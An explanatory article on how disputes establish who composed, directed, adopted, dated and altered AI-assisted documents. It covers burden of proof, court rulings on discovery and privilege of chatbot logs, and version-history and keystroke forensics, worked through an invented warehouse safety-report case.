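# Proving who wrote an AI-assisted document: provenance and human authorship in disputes

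## What has to be proved, and who has to prove it

An AI-assisted document is a text for which a person used a generative AI system, such as ChatGPT, at any stage, from polishing one sentence to drafting the whole. Its provenance is the history of what produced it, from what inputs, through which changes and when. That history usually matters only in a dispute, such as when a university suspects that a student has handed in a chatbot's essay, or when a defence lawyer doubts that a police report contains the officer's own recollection. Whoever decides the dispute has the finished text, any surviving files, and the two parties' conflicting accounts of how the text was written.

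### A disputed safety report

In this invented case, an engineer inspects a storage platform in a warehouse and signs a 1,200-word safety report, dated 3 March, on the load the platform can bear. The platform goes into use on 4 March. In April it collapses under four and a half tonnes, and the warehouse's owner sues. The owner says that a chatbot drafted the report and that the engineer finished it only after the platform was in use. The engineer replies that the report set a limit of four tonnes, but the limit in the owner's copy is five.

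"Who wrote it?" is too loose a question for this quarrel. It contains at least five:

- composition: who or what chose the words;
- direction: who instructed whoever or whatever chose them;
- adoption: who vouched for the result as their own;
- date: when the text existed in the form now in dispute;
- integrity: whether anyone has changed it since.

Suppose both sides know every fact. On 3 March the engineer typed site measurements and a conclusion into the chatbot, asked for a report in the usual form, rejected two versions and pasted the third into a word processor. About 900 of the final 1,200 words are the chatbot's; the engineer typed the other 300. The engineer then read and corrected the whole report and signed it on 5 March, but left the date at the top as 3 March. A week later one of the owner's employees changed the limit from four tonnes to five.

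On these facts, the chatbot did most of the composition. The engineer directed the work by supplying the measurements and the conclusion and choosing among three versions, but adopted only the text with the four-tonne limit. The date is right for the inspection and the first draft but wrong for the signature. Integrity fails in only one digit, but that digit matters most to the lawsuit. If a judge asked only whether AI wrote the report, the answer would be that it wrote three-quarters of it, which would not help decide the case.

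In *Who Wrote This?*, the mathematical biologist Schnell (2026) describes sorting documents into "human" and "AI" as applying a rule, *Y* = *g*(*Z*), that reduces a document's full history, *Z*, to one of two labels. The rule might label a document "AI" if any machine-made words survive, if most of the surviving words are machine-made, if a machine wrote the first draft, or if the argument began with the machine. The safety report is AI-written under the first three rules but not under the last.

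A reader cannot tell from the finished text how a document was written. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four cases that tests on finished text cannot reliably identify: a human draft polished by AI, a human draft translated by AI, human prose that resembles AI prose, and an AI draft polished by a human. An employer or a court might treat each case differently.

### Older ways of dividing authorship

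In his 2002 work on attribution, Harold Love divided authorship into four functions, which different people may perform. As the forensic linguist Grant summarises them in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), they are precursory authorship (the earlier texts a writer draws on), executive authorship (putting the words together), revisionary authorship (editing) and declarative authorship (signing off). Executive and revisionary authorship together make up composition, and declarative authorship is adoption. Love's list has no separate place for giving instructions, which is often all that a person using a chatbot does before signing.

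Archivists distinguish a document's author from its writer. In diplomatics, the study of how documents come into being and take their form, the author is the person who issues a document, or by whose command or in whose name someone else issues it. The writer is the person responsible for its wording. Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1990) gives the example of letters patent of George III, where the King was the author and a lieutenant-governor in Lower Canada was the writer. Duranti also rejected a proposal to credit software designers with part of the authorship of electronic records. On this view, software is an instrument that embodies human choices, so WordPerfect is not the author of a letter typed in it. That reasoning fits a word processor better than a chatbot, which produces phrases that neither its user nor its maker specified. But a chatbot is still not an author in Duranti's sense, because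 it has no authority to issue a document.

Some people now direct the writing of a document without composing it themselves. An AI system composed *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a research paper about that same system. The paper's human authors say that no one person wrote the material sentence by sentence, but that people steered about 500 separate composition projects, corrected errors, decided which ideas deserved attention and took responsibility for the result.

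A signature or byline is therefore good evidence that someone adopted a text, but poor evidence that they composed it. Psychological research supports this. People often do not feel that they own text that AI generated for them, yet still declare themselves its authors. Draxler and colleagues named this pattern the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", and *I, Robot?* (2025) reviews it. The feeling of ownership grows mainly with the person's influence over the output.

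How much work adoption requires depends on the setting. The closest published parallel to the safety report is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. In that case, an environmental engineer fed a client's information into an AI program, obtained a first draft of a report after a few prompts, checked key facts against journal articles, adjusted some wording and applied a professional seal. The same engineer used an AI tool for design drawings and gave them only a cursory look. The drawings had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board held that the report remained under the engineer's "direction and control", but that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the drawings, which the society defines as active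 engagement from conception to completion. Both findings depended on what the engineer did before sealing, not on how much the AI had composed.

The society's definition also rules out mere review after the fact, which a strict reader could hold against the report. The board also criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without consent. In its discussion, the board treated AI's contribution as large enough to warrant telling the client, but it concluded that there was no duty to do so unless the contract created one. The opinion is an ethics ruling and does not have the force of law. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, which does regulate the profession in its state, takes the compatible position that AI software is a tool and that the board's rules do not directly ban it.

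The board in the NSPE case gave too little attention to the client's remark that the report read as if two authors had written it, with a polished introduction and a rougher analysis of the data. Answers to the five questions can change from paragraph to paragraph. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) therefore wants writers to describe AI's part by section and paragraph, with separate entries for how the text was generated, how far a human controlled it and whether anyone evaluated it. In the warehouse case, the questions matter most for the sentence that states the load limit, and the origin of the other 1,180 or so words may hardly matter.

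*Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* explains that archivists judge a record's integrity by asking whether anyone has altered it since its creation and, if so, whether the alteration changed its essential character. Correcting a spelling would not change that character, but changing a quantity from four tonnes to five would.

### How people draft with AI, and the traces they leave

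The simplest way to draft with AI is to type a prompt and read the reply. A user who is dissatisfied with the reply regenerates it or changes the prompt, then pastes the useful parts into a word processor and edits them there. Other tools work inside the editing program and offer autocompletion, rewriting and local suggestions. *CoWriter* (2026) distinguishes these tools from agentic systems, in which the AI actively takes part in the writing. In the most automated case, an agent receives a goal, then plans, writes and saves the document without supervision.

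| Step | Left with the user | Left in the editing program | Left with the AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | Chat history; files from the chatbot's app | Nothing | The exchange, account and time, for as long as the provider keeps them |
| Regeneration | The chosen reply, sometimes the rejected ones | Nothing | Possibly every version |
| Pasting | Little beyond the chat itself | A block of text that arrives all at once | Nothing |
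| Editing by hand | Saved copies | Versions; keystrokes, if the program logs them | Nothing |
| AI suggestion inside the editor | The changed text | The suggestion and its acceptance, if logged | The request and the suggestion |
| Unattended agent | The opening instruction; the agent's log of its actions | Saves, insertions, sometimes simulated typing | The agent's calls to the model |

A user's own computer can hold detailed traces of AI use. LM Studio, a program that runs language models on a personal computer, saves each conversation in a file with the prompts, replies, model name and timestamps, and the filename records when the session started, to the millisecond. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) calls these files the "crown jewel" for an investigator. But they are ordinary text files that the user can delete or rewrite, and because the model runs locally, there may be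 no provider's copy to compare them with. The device is also worth searching when the chatbot is hosted. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Shahid and Imteaj (2025) set out to recover the traces that one such app leaves behind.

No single record shows how text got from a chatbot into a document. The chat history shows the chatbot's reply but not whether anyone used it, while the editing program records that a block of text was pasted but not where it came from. To prove composition, someone has to match the two. A record of typing doesn't prove that the typist composed the text, because a person can copy a chatbot's reply from the screen by hand. An agent can also do the typing. Zhu and colleagues, whose writing platform records typed, pasted and AI-assisted text separately, had OpenAI's Codex operate the editor in a person's place to test whether software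 could detect the difference.

### Who must prove it, and how firmly

EBSCO's *Burden of proof* divides the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence for the issue to be worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, jury or panel. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of persuasion loses. In disputes over AI-assisted documents, the evidence will often be evenly balanced because the records are so often incomplete.

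In most civil cases the claimant bears the burden of proof and must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the claim is more likely true than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that preponderance is the default in civil litigation. A stricter standard applies only where a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases where the government takes unusual coercive action, such as taking away a person's citizenship. The burden can also fall on a defendant. In *Carrera*, the employer being sued had to prove that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay.

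The prosecution must prove a criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt. According to the encyclopedia entry *Burden of Proof*, this has been a constitutional requirement in the United States since a Supreme Court decision in 1970. A judge who thinks it 70 per cent likely that the engineer knowingly misdated the report could find so in the owner's civil claim, but could not convict the engineer of falsifying a record.

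The civil standard is somewhat flexible. A University of Cambridge discussion of disciplinary standards quotes a 1995 House of Lords judgment: "The more improbable the event, the stronger must be the evidence". Modest evidence may establish that someone carelessly misdated a report by two days, which is a common mistake, but a panel should require more before finding that someone forged an inspection, which is rarer.

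Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence counts once the court considers it. Admissible evidence can still deserve little weight. In the early 1990s, British and Irish defence teams used a charting method called CUSUM, which supposedly exposed passages by a second author, and it helped to persuade the Court of Appeal in London that one conviction was wrongful. Grant recounts that at least five academic studies between 1992 and 1994 then found serious faults in the method. University panels and editors seldom have formal rules of admissibility, so they mostly have to decide how much weight evidence deserves.

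### Which question decides which dispute

In copyright cases, the first thing to prove is who composed the work, because US law protects only what a human contributed. Noti-Victor argues in *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI* that this shifts infringement suits from reading the work to investigating how it was made, because AI-generated and human passages often look alike. In the US, registration within five years of first publication counts as proof that the copyright is valid until the defendant rebuts it, though after a successful challenge the owner may have to prove which portions a human wrote, as the National Law Review notes.

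Chinese courts also consider how the claimant directed the AI. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) reports a ruling on an AI-generated image in which the court expected the claimant to explain and provide evidence of the prompts, selection and modifications. The claimant had kept no original generation records and offered only re-creations made during the lawsuit. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright* describes this gap in the evidence as decisive.

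When someone is accused of undisclosed AI use, the accuser has the burden of proof. The OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, says in its *Casework Note* (2025) that the university must prove, on the balance of probability, that the student did what it alleges, and that the student need not disprove it. The university's rule has to be established before anyone looks at the evidence because, as Schnell observes, a student can undoubtedly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help.

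| Dispute | Question that usually decides it | Who usually carries the burden | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Composition; in China also direction | The claimant, with help in the US from a timely registration | Civil |
| Undisclosed AI use | Composition, or direction if the rule also bans AI ideas and outlines | The university, publisher or employer that makes the accusation | Civil, in most UK universities |
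| A witness's or officer's statement | Adoption: whether the signer can vouch for it from memory, apart from any duty to disclose AI drafting | The side that relies on the statement | Depends on the proceeding |
| Intent | Direction, because prompts may reveal a purpose; also date | The prosecutor, or the claimant in a civil case | Criminal or civil |
| An AI agent's document | Direction and adoption: who set the agent to work, and who accepted or authorised the result | The side that wants to hold a person to the document | Usually civil |

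The warehouse suit divides up in the same way. The owner must prove that the engineer was negligent. It matters little that the chatbot wrote 900 words, since a wrong load limit is equally dangerous whoever wrote it; what the engineer checked before signing matters much more. The owner also alleges that the signature was late and so has to prove it. The owner relies on the five-tonne copy for the load limit and must show that the engineer delivered that copy. The engineer would be wise to produce the four-tonne version and the email used to send it. But if the judge finds the two copies equally credible, the owner has not proved that the engineer ever approved five tonnes.

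## Preserving and obtaining chat logs and drafts

The four-tonne version and the email can help the engineer only if both still exist when the case begins. Drafts and chat logs are often lost without anyone meaning to hide them, because people delete old conversations, employers close the accounts of staff who leave, and editing programs discard old versions. Each side should therefore list where records are kept, stop their deletion, export what it can reach, note who handled each copy, and then demand the other side's records. On the first day, each side should also send a letter asking the other to keep its records, because an opponent who deletes files after receiving it will struggle to call the loss an accident.

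### Securing the records

| Place | What to save | What can destroy or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| User's chatbot account | Every relevant conversation in full, uploaded files, account settings | Deletion by the user, an automatic-deletion setting, closing the account |
| User's devices | Original files, downloads, the chatbot app's folder, browser history | Everyday use, reinstalling software, replacing the laptop |
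| Editing program | The document in its original format, with its version history and comments | Keeping only a PDF, pasting the text into a new file, expiry of old versions |
| Employer's systems | Emails with attachments, backups, logs from a company AI account | Routine clear-outs, staff departures |
| AI provider | Whatever the provider still holds, including chats the user has deleted | The provider's own deletion schedule |

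In the warehouse case, the engineer cannot access one of the most important records. The engineer's mail server can show that the report said four tonnes when it was sent, but the evidence that an employee opened it a week later and changed the four to a five is probably on the owner's system.

To preserve the material, someone has to turn off automatic deletion and tell everyone with access, in writing, to leave the material alone. US lawyers call this a litigation hold. The hold should cover use as well as deletion, because typing a new prompt into an old conversation adds to the record, and opening and saving a draft can overwrite its last-modified date.

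The provider may not keep its copy for long. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, said they would normally erase consumers' deleted conversations from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. If the engineer deleted the chat on 10 April, the provider's copy could be gone by 10 May, well before most lawsuits reach the exchange of documents. Business accounts often have different retention periods, and providers revise their terms, so a party should read the provider's page on the day the work starts and save a dated copy. The policy in force at the time of the chat can also matter in court. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, relied on an archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy from February 2025 to decide how much confidentiality a Claude user could have expected that year.

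The provider's export function is usually the best way to copy a chat, because it can capture times and message identifiers that copying from the screen leaves out. The person exporting should keep the original file untouched, work from a duplicate, and record a hash of the original, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the file changes. They should also keep a handling note of who made the copy, when, from which account and how, and who has held it since. These steps help with authentication, which means showing later that the file is what its owner says it is. The hash can't rule out edits made to the chat before the export; that requires a tamper-evident log set up in advance.

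### How a copy can mislead

A screenshot is the weakest kind of copy. It shows one screenful, usually without the account name or exact time, and anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before capturing it. Even an unaltered screenshot can mislead if it leaves out the prompt. Suppose the owner produces a screenshot of the chatbot's reply giving a limit of five tonnes. The engineer might have asked for that limit, or might have asked what extra bracing it would need.

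Selective exports cause similar trouble. The engineer rejected two versions of the report before pasting in the third, and may be tempted to hand over only the exchange that produced the third. But if the engineer rejected the first two because they gave the wrong limit, they are the best evidence that the engineer was checking the chatbot's work. If they emerge later from another source, omitting them will look like concealment.

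When a user edits an earlier prompt or regenerates a reply, many chatbots split the conversation into two branches and display only one. A printout of the visible branch then makes it look as if the user got the final answer on the first attempt. Some export files record which message follows which, so they may show a branch that the screen hides, or a gap where someone removed one. An examiner should ask for the export file rather than rely on a printout.

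A shared account raises a different doubt, because a log links words to a login, not a person. If a junior colleague uses the engineer's password, the log proves only that someone at the firm typed in the measurements. Login times, the device used, diaries and details that only one of them knew may help show who typed them.

### Privilege and work product

In US civil cases, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine usually exempts material prepared for litigation.

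Neither protects the engineer's chat of 3 March, because no lawyer took part, nobody expected a lawsuit, and the engineer was doing ordinary business. Most logs that show who wrote a disputed document are also unprotected, since people normally write the document before the dispute begins. A chat in May in which the engineer asked how to answer the owner's claim would be a harder case, and most of the recent rulings concern chats like that.

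Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on possible defences when he knew that prosecutors were investigating. He had lawyers, but they had not suggested or directed this. FBI agents who searched his home in November 2025 seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected his lawyers' claims to both protections.

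Rakoff found that the exchanges failed at least two, if not all three, parts of the privilege test. Claude is not a lawyer, which alone was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's policy allowed it to train on users' prompts and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The third part, the purpose of the exchanges, "perhaps presents a closer call", the judge wrote. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they hadn't directed him to use it, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. If they had directed him, the judge added, Claude might arguably have functioned as a lawyer's agent. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards.

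The work-product claim failed because no lawyer had prepared the documents or asked for them, and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, even if they influenced it later.

On 10 February 2026, the same day Judge Rakoff announced that decision from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in a civil case. Judge Rakoff's written reasons followed on 17 February, so commentators sometimes date the Michigan order a week before *Heppner*. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco, Inc. over her employment, without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused the demand first because it came 18 days after the discovery deadline. In the alternative, the judge held that the material was irrelevant or not worth the burden, and that it was work product in any event. The federal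 rule covers documents prepared for litigation "by another party or its representative", and a litigant without a lawyer can invoke it. Using ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and AI programs are "tools, not persons". The reasoning is useful to other litigants, but it is a magistrate judge's alternative ground for refusing a late motion, so it has limited force as precedent.

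Proskauer, a law firm, reads the two decisions as applying one framework to different facts, which understates the disagreement between them. The facts do differ, since Heppner, in a criminal case, had lawyers who did not direct the work, while Warner was in effect her own lawyer in a civil one. But Judge Rakoff also held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier case in which the same court had protected a party's own material without asking whether a lawyer directed it. *Shih* was a civil case, so the difference between civil and criminal proceedings can't fully explain the split. A represented party in a civil suit who prepares alone with a chatbot would probably lose under Judge Rakoff's reasoning, but has a good argument under the text Judge Patti relied on. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues*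 (2026) called the work-product half of *Heppner* surprising, which seems fair.

The judges also disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as disclosing it to a third party. In *Heppner*, this question bore on privilege. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) summarises the case as holding that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection, but Judge Rakoff did not decide that question because he found that work-product protection did not apply.

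### The rulings that followed

Later decisions have mostly favoured the person using the chatbot. *AI Privilege*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, lists *Morgan v. V2X*, in which a federal court in Colorado held in March 2026 that a self-represented litigant's AI use can be work product. The court still made the litigant name any AI tool that had received the other side's confidential material. A federal court in New Mexico adopted the Colorado court's reasoning the following month.

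In June, a New York court considered a subpoena that the plaintiffs in a business dispute had served on OpenAI for the ChatGPT prompts, uploads and replies of John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. The subpoena covered everything used to draft court filings and every prompt that mentioned the plaintiffs. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found *Morgan* more persuasive than *Heppner* and quashed the subpoena, but warned Recchio that misusing AI in the lawsuit could bring sanctions. New York's protection covers only material that the person claiming it prepared *solely* in anticipation of litigation, a condition that a careless user could easily fail to meet. If a chat about the lawsuit also covers next month's invoices, the other side could dispute whether it qualifies.

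The Texas Business Court had gone further a day earlier, on 3 June, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The ChatGPT user was a principal of the plaintiff company, neither a lawyer nor self-represented, which makes the facts closer to those of *Heppner*. After reading the chats in private, Judge Grant Dorfman protected most of what was in dispute, but he ordered the company to hand over certain pages that were not work product and all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT. Foley & Lardner calls the ruling an express rejection of *Heppner*. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reads it more narrowly, saying the judge found *Heppner* irrelevant because the Texas rule governed, and that rule expressly covers material prepared "by or for a party". If Spencer Fane is right, the decision does not affect the federal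 disagreement. The Texas Lawbook notes that the decision is only a minute entry, not a final ruling.

An opponent may overcome work-product protection by showing substantial need for the material and undue hardship in getting its equivalent elsewhere, though judges protect a party's strategy and opinions more strongly than the facts it has collected. In July 2026 Spencer Fane expected these questions to remain open until the federal courts of appeals took them up. In the meantime, a represented client who wants to use a chatbot on a case would do well to have the lawyer direct the work in writing. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) adds that business tools with strong contractual promises of confidentiality fare better than consumer ones.

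The United Kingdom's Upper Tribunal took a stricter line on public chatbots in *Munir*, an immigration case decided in November 2025. It warned lawyers, as Charlotin quotes it, that putting client letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain", breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It contrasted such tools with closed ones such as Microsoft Copilot. The technical description is wrong, since ChatGPT is not open source and a private chat does not appear on the public internet, so a later court might look more closely at the terms of the particular account. For now, though, a British solicitor would be unwise to rely on the American idea that a chatbot is merely a tool.

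### Using AI to make the evidence

Work-product protection shrinks when a party wants the court to rely on an AI system's output. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers allege that Claude reproduced their song lyrics, and they prompted Claude themselves to prove it. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen treated the prompts of the publishers' lawyers as work product. By December the publishers planned to have their investigators and client witnesses testify that prompts "anyone could do" still produced lyrics after Anthropic had added safeguards.

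That plan opened the investigation to scrutiny. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), the judge ordered the publishers to produce all of those witnesses' prompts and the replies from after the suit began, including failed attempts. Anthropic could not properly cross-examine a witness about the successes without knowing what else the witness had tried. Lawyers' prompts remained only partly protected. The production order, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025), also covers prompts that lawyers drafted and gave to investigators to run.

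The judge refused to make the publishers produce their prompts from before the suit. The publishers meant to use those prompts mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that any infringement was wilful, so the wording of each failed prompt mattered less. The judge instead required them to give counts of successes and failures, reasoning that if they were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator".

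The same reasoning applies when someone tries to prove that a chatbot wrote a text by getting it to write the text again. A university might type an essay question into ChatGPT and show a disciplinary panel a reply that resembles the student's essay. A close match would be worth discussing if it came from two attempts, but would be very weak evidence if it took 200. A panel has no formal discovery rules, but it can and should ask how many attempts the university made.

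Expert witnesses face a broader duty. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert is the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. A research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the relevant documents in a large body of Shell's files, and Oreskes described the AI as a "sieve". Shell asked for the prompts. The foundation said it had used search terms, not prompts, but according to the law firm Dechert, the assistant had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration.

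In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts or swear that none existed. He treated the way an expert narrows down the documents as part of the expert's method, which the other side may examine (order excerpted in Volokh, 2026, *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery*). The district judge put the order on hold while considering the foundation's objection.

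Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Judge Vernon Oliver rejected the objection in November 2026, affirming the order and adding a second ground. He held that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reads are part of "the basis" for the expert's opinions, which federal rules require the expert's report to disclose even if nobody requests it. The foundation has until 18 December to comply. It may have little to hand over, because the team ran the model through a cloud service and kept no complete record of the prompts. An expert who asks an AI system to compare two writing samples in an authorship dispute should therefore save every prompt and reply from the first session onward.

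### Asking the AI provider

A party who cannot get a chat log from its author may consider asking the company that runs the chatbot. The best-known order requiring a company to produce logs is of limited help in proving authorship. News publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to see how people use ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported in November that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered the company to hand over 20 million logs. OpenAI had offered to search for the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the judge considered that the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, its argument that copyright law permits what it did.

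District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that had satisfied Judge Wang: the logs were a sample from tens of billions, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with them. The sample therefore contained at most about one log in a thousand, without names. It can show how people in general use ChatGPT, but it is nearly useless for showing whether one engineer used it on 3 March.

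A subpoena for a named person's account is the more relevant tool, and *Assini* suggests how to draft one. The request there failed because it sought a self-represented litigant's preparation for the case. The warehouse owner could avoid that objection by asking only for chats about the platform from 3 to 5 March, before anyone was considering a lawsuit. Even then, the owner should ask the engineer first, because the engineer can export the conversation in an afternoon and a judge will want to know why the owner needs to involve OpenAI.

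### Logs as evidence of purpose

A chat log can also show what someone was trying to achieve, which is often unclear from the finished document. *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* was a Delaware lawsuit over an extra payment of up to $250 million that the games company Krafton might owe the former owners of a studio it had bought. Krafton's chief executive had asked ChatGPT how to avoid the payment. The Court of Chancery ruled against Krafton in March 2026 and drew on those exchanges to describe what the company had set out to do.

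People ask chatbots about many things they never do, so a prompt is stronger evidence of purpose when later conduct matches it. In the warehouse case, the date at the top of the report might be a mistake. That would be hard to believe if the log from 5 March contained a request to make the report look as though the engineer had signed it two days earlier, and the engineer then sent it out with the old date. A mistake would be more plausible if the engineer had instead asked which date normally goes at the top of an inspection report.

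## Reconstructing how the text was written from versions and keystrokes

Investigators use process records to find out how a chatbot's words got into a document and what happened to them afterward. Software creates these records while a person writes, and they include saved versions, keystrokes, pastes and accepted AI suggestions. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that software has to record keystrokes during the writing because they can't be recovered from a finished file. Thibault's company sells keystroke-logging software, but the point is clearly right.

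### What the records contain

A version history is a series of saved states of a document, usually with times and account names. Comparing two consecutive states shows which words appeared or disappeared, but often not how. If 1,400 characters appear between saves five minutes apart, the writer may have pasted them or typed them at about 60 words a minute.

A keystroke log is much more detailed than a set of saved versions. *The KLiCKe Corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) presents logs for 4,992 essays. For each key press or mouse click, the logs record when the key or button was pressed and released, the pause since the previous press, the cursor's position, the exact change to the text, and a label such as "input" or "replace". An analyst can replay the whole session from these records.

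Researchers also try to infer what the writer was doing. *IRIS* (2026), a system for displaying document histories, treats a long pause before a burst of typing as planning, fast typing with few pauses as drafting, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. These interpretations are reasonable on average, but during any single long pause the writer could equally have been on the phone.

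| Record | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Text added and deleted between saves; times; account | Whether the writer typed or pasted new text; pauses; words that came and went between saves |
| Keystroke log | Key presses, deletions, pastes and pauses | The source of pasted text; work in other programs |
| Authorship report | Labels for typed, pasted and AI-inserted text; sometimes a replay | Work before tracking began or on another device |
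| Dedicated writing platform | All of these, plus use of the platform's own AI | Whatever the writer does outside the platform |

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that shows an AI-suggested sentence in grey until the writer accepts it, when it turns black like the rest of the text. After that, only a log of the acceptance can show that the sentence came from the model. The writer's own impression is a poor substitute for that log. When the researchers adapted the suggestions to a sample of each writer's prose, participants used about five percentage points more AI text, yet felt more strongly that the result was theirs.

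### Grammarly Authorship and Humanly

Grammarly Authorship tracks writing in Google Docs and Microsoft Word once the user switches it on. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, it can identify text pasted from ChatGPT or Wikipedia if the user gives it access to the clipboard. Without that access, it labels the text "copied from an unknown source". It also keeps deleted passages and the user's prompts to AI tools.

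The tracking data stays on one device, so if the writer later types on a second computer, the earlier work is labeled "Unknown". Clearing the browser's Google Docs data erases the record, and in Word the history may become unreliable after 20 pages. Writers can also share a report without the replay, so anyone who receives only the percentages should ask for the replay.

Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a report on one of the site's own articles. The report classed 92 per cent of the text as typed directly and 3 per cent as typed and then corrected. Another 2 per cent came from a CBS News article. The remaining 3 per cent, classed as "unknown", was the writer's own opening sentence, which he had drafted in a different editor.

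The labels have also been wrong in the other direction. Until late 2025, Grammarly labeled AI text as "Typed by a Human" if the user had put it through Grammarly's "Humanize" tool. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) confirmed that Grammarly had fixed this, so a "typed" label from before the fix is less reliable than one from after it. Grammarly still labeled text that Google's Gemini generated inside a Google Doc as "Unknown", because nobody had typed or pasted it. An "Unknown" label therefore doesn't prove whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

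Humanly, the research platform built by Zhu and colleagues, closes some of these gaps by having people write inside it. It logs 27 kinds of activity, including eight kinds of AI assistance and each time the writer leaves or returns to the window. At the end it issues a certificate with the log, a replay and the rules that applied to the task. A digital signature protects selected fields, so a reader can check whether anyone has altered them since. Zhu and colleagues found no such signature in seven rival products, though they relied on public documentation and were judging their own system.

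The record is incomplete even with a signature. The log might show that a student left the window for four minutes, but not whether the student consulted ChatGPT or answered the door.

In the test with OpenAI's Codex, Humanly's program for spotting automated typing flagged 17 of the agent's 20 sessions and none of the 17 human sessions. That is encouraging, but 17 human sessions are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even a program that wrongly flagged 16 per cent of human sessions would flag none of 17 about one time in twenty.

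### Composing and copying

Several studies have tested whether typing patterns can distinguish someone composing a text from someone copying it. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) paid people to retype, word for word, 500 good essays that others had written under a 30-minute limit. The original writers inserted an average of 308 characters into earlier text and deleted 115 words, while the copyists inserted 11 characters and deleted 17 words. The original writers' pauses were about twice as long, but the copyists paused more often in the middle of words, perhaps because they could hold only a little of the source in memory at a time.

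A model trained on most of these logs misclassified only three of the 300 it was not trained on. The paper is inconsistent about whether one or two of those three were genuine essays mistaken for copies, a difference that matters if the method is to support accusations. One writer under suspicion had deleted nothing. Crossley and colleagues thought the writer might have used an early AI model or might simply have planned carefully and typed well, but they could not tell which from the log.

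People wrote the copied essays in that experiment, but *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) used text from ChatGPT. In that study, 69 students in Korea answered questions unaided, retyped ChatGPT's answers, and paraphrased them. The paraphrases were the hardest to identify for both the study's models and human judges. A paraphraser does some of the composition, choosing and revising words, but takes the ideas from the chatbot.

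Reported accuracy varies with the task. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) cites more than 95 per cent in a controlled copying experiment and more than 90 per cent in large-scale assessments. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) addressed the broader task of separating AI-assisted from unassisted writing, and reported 75 to 86 per cent.

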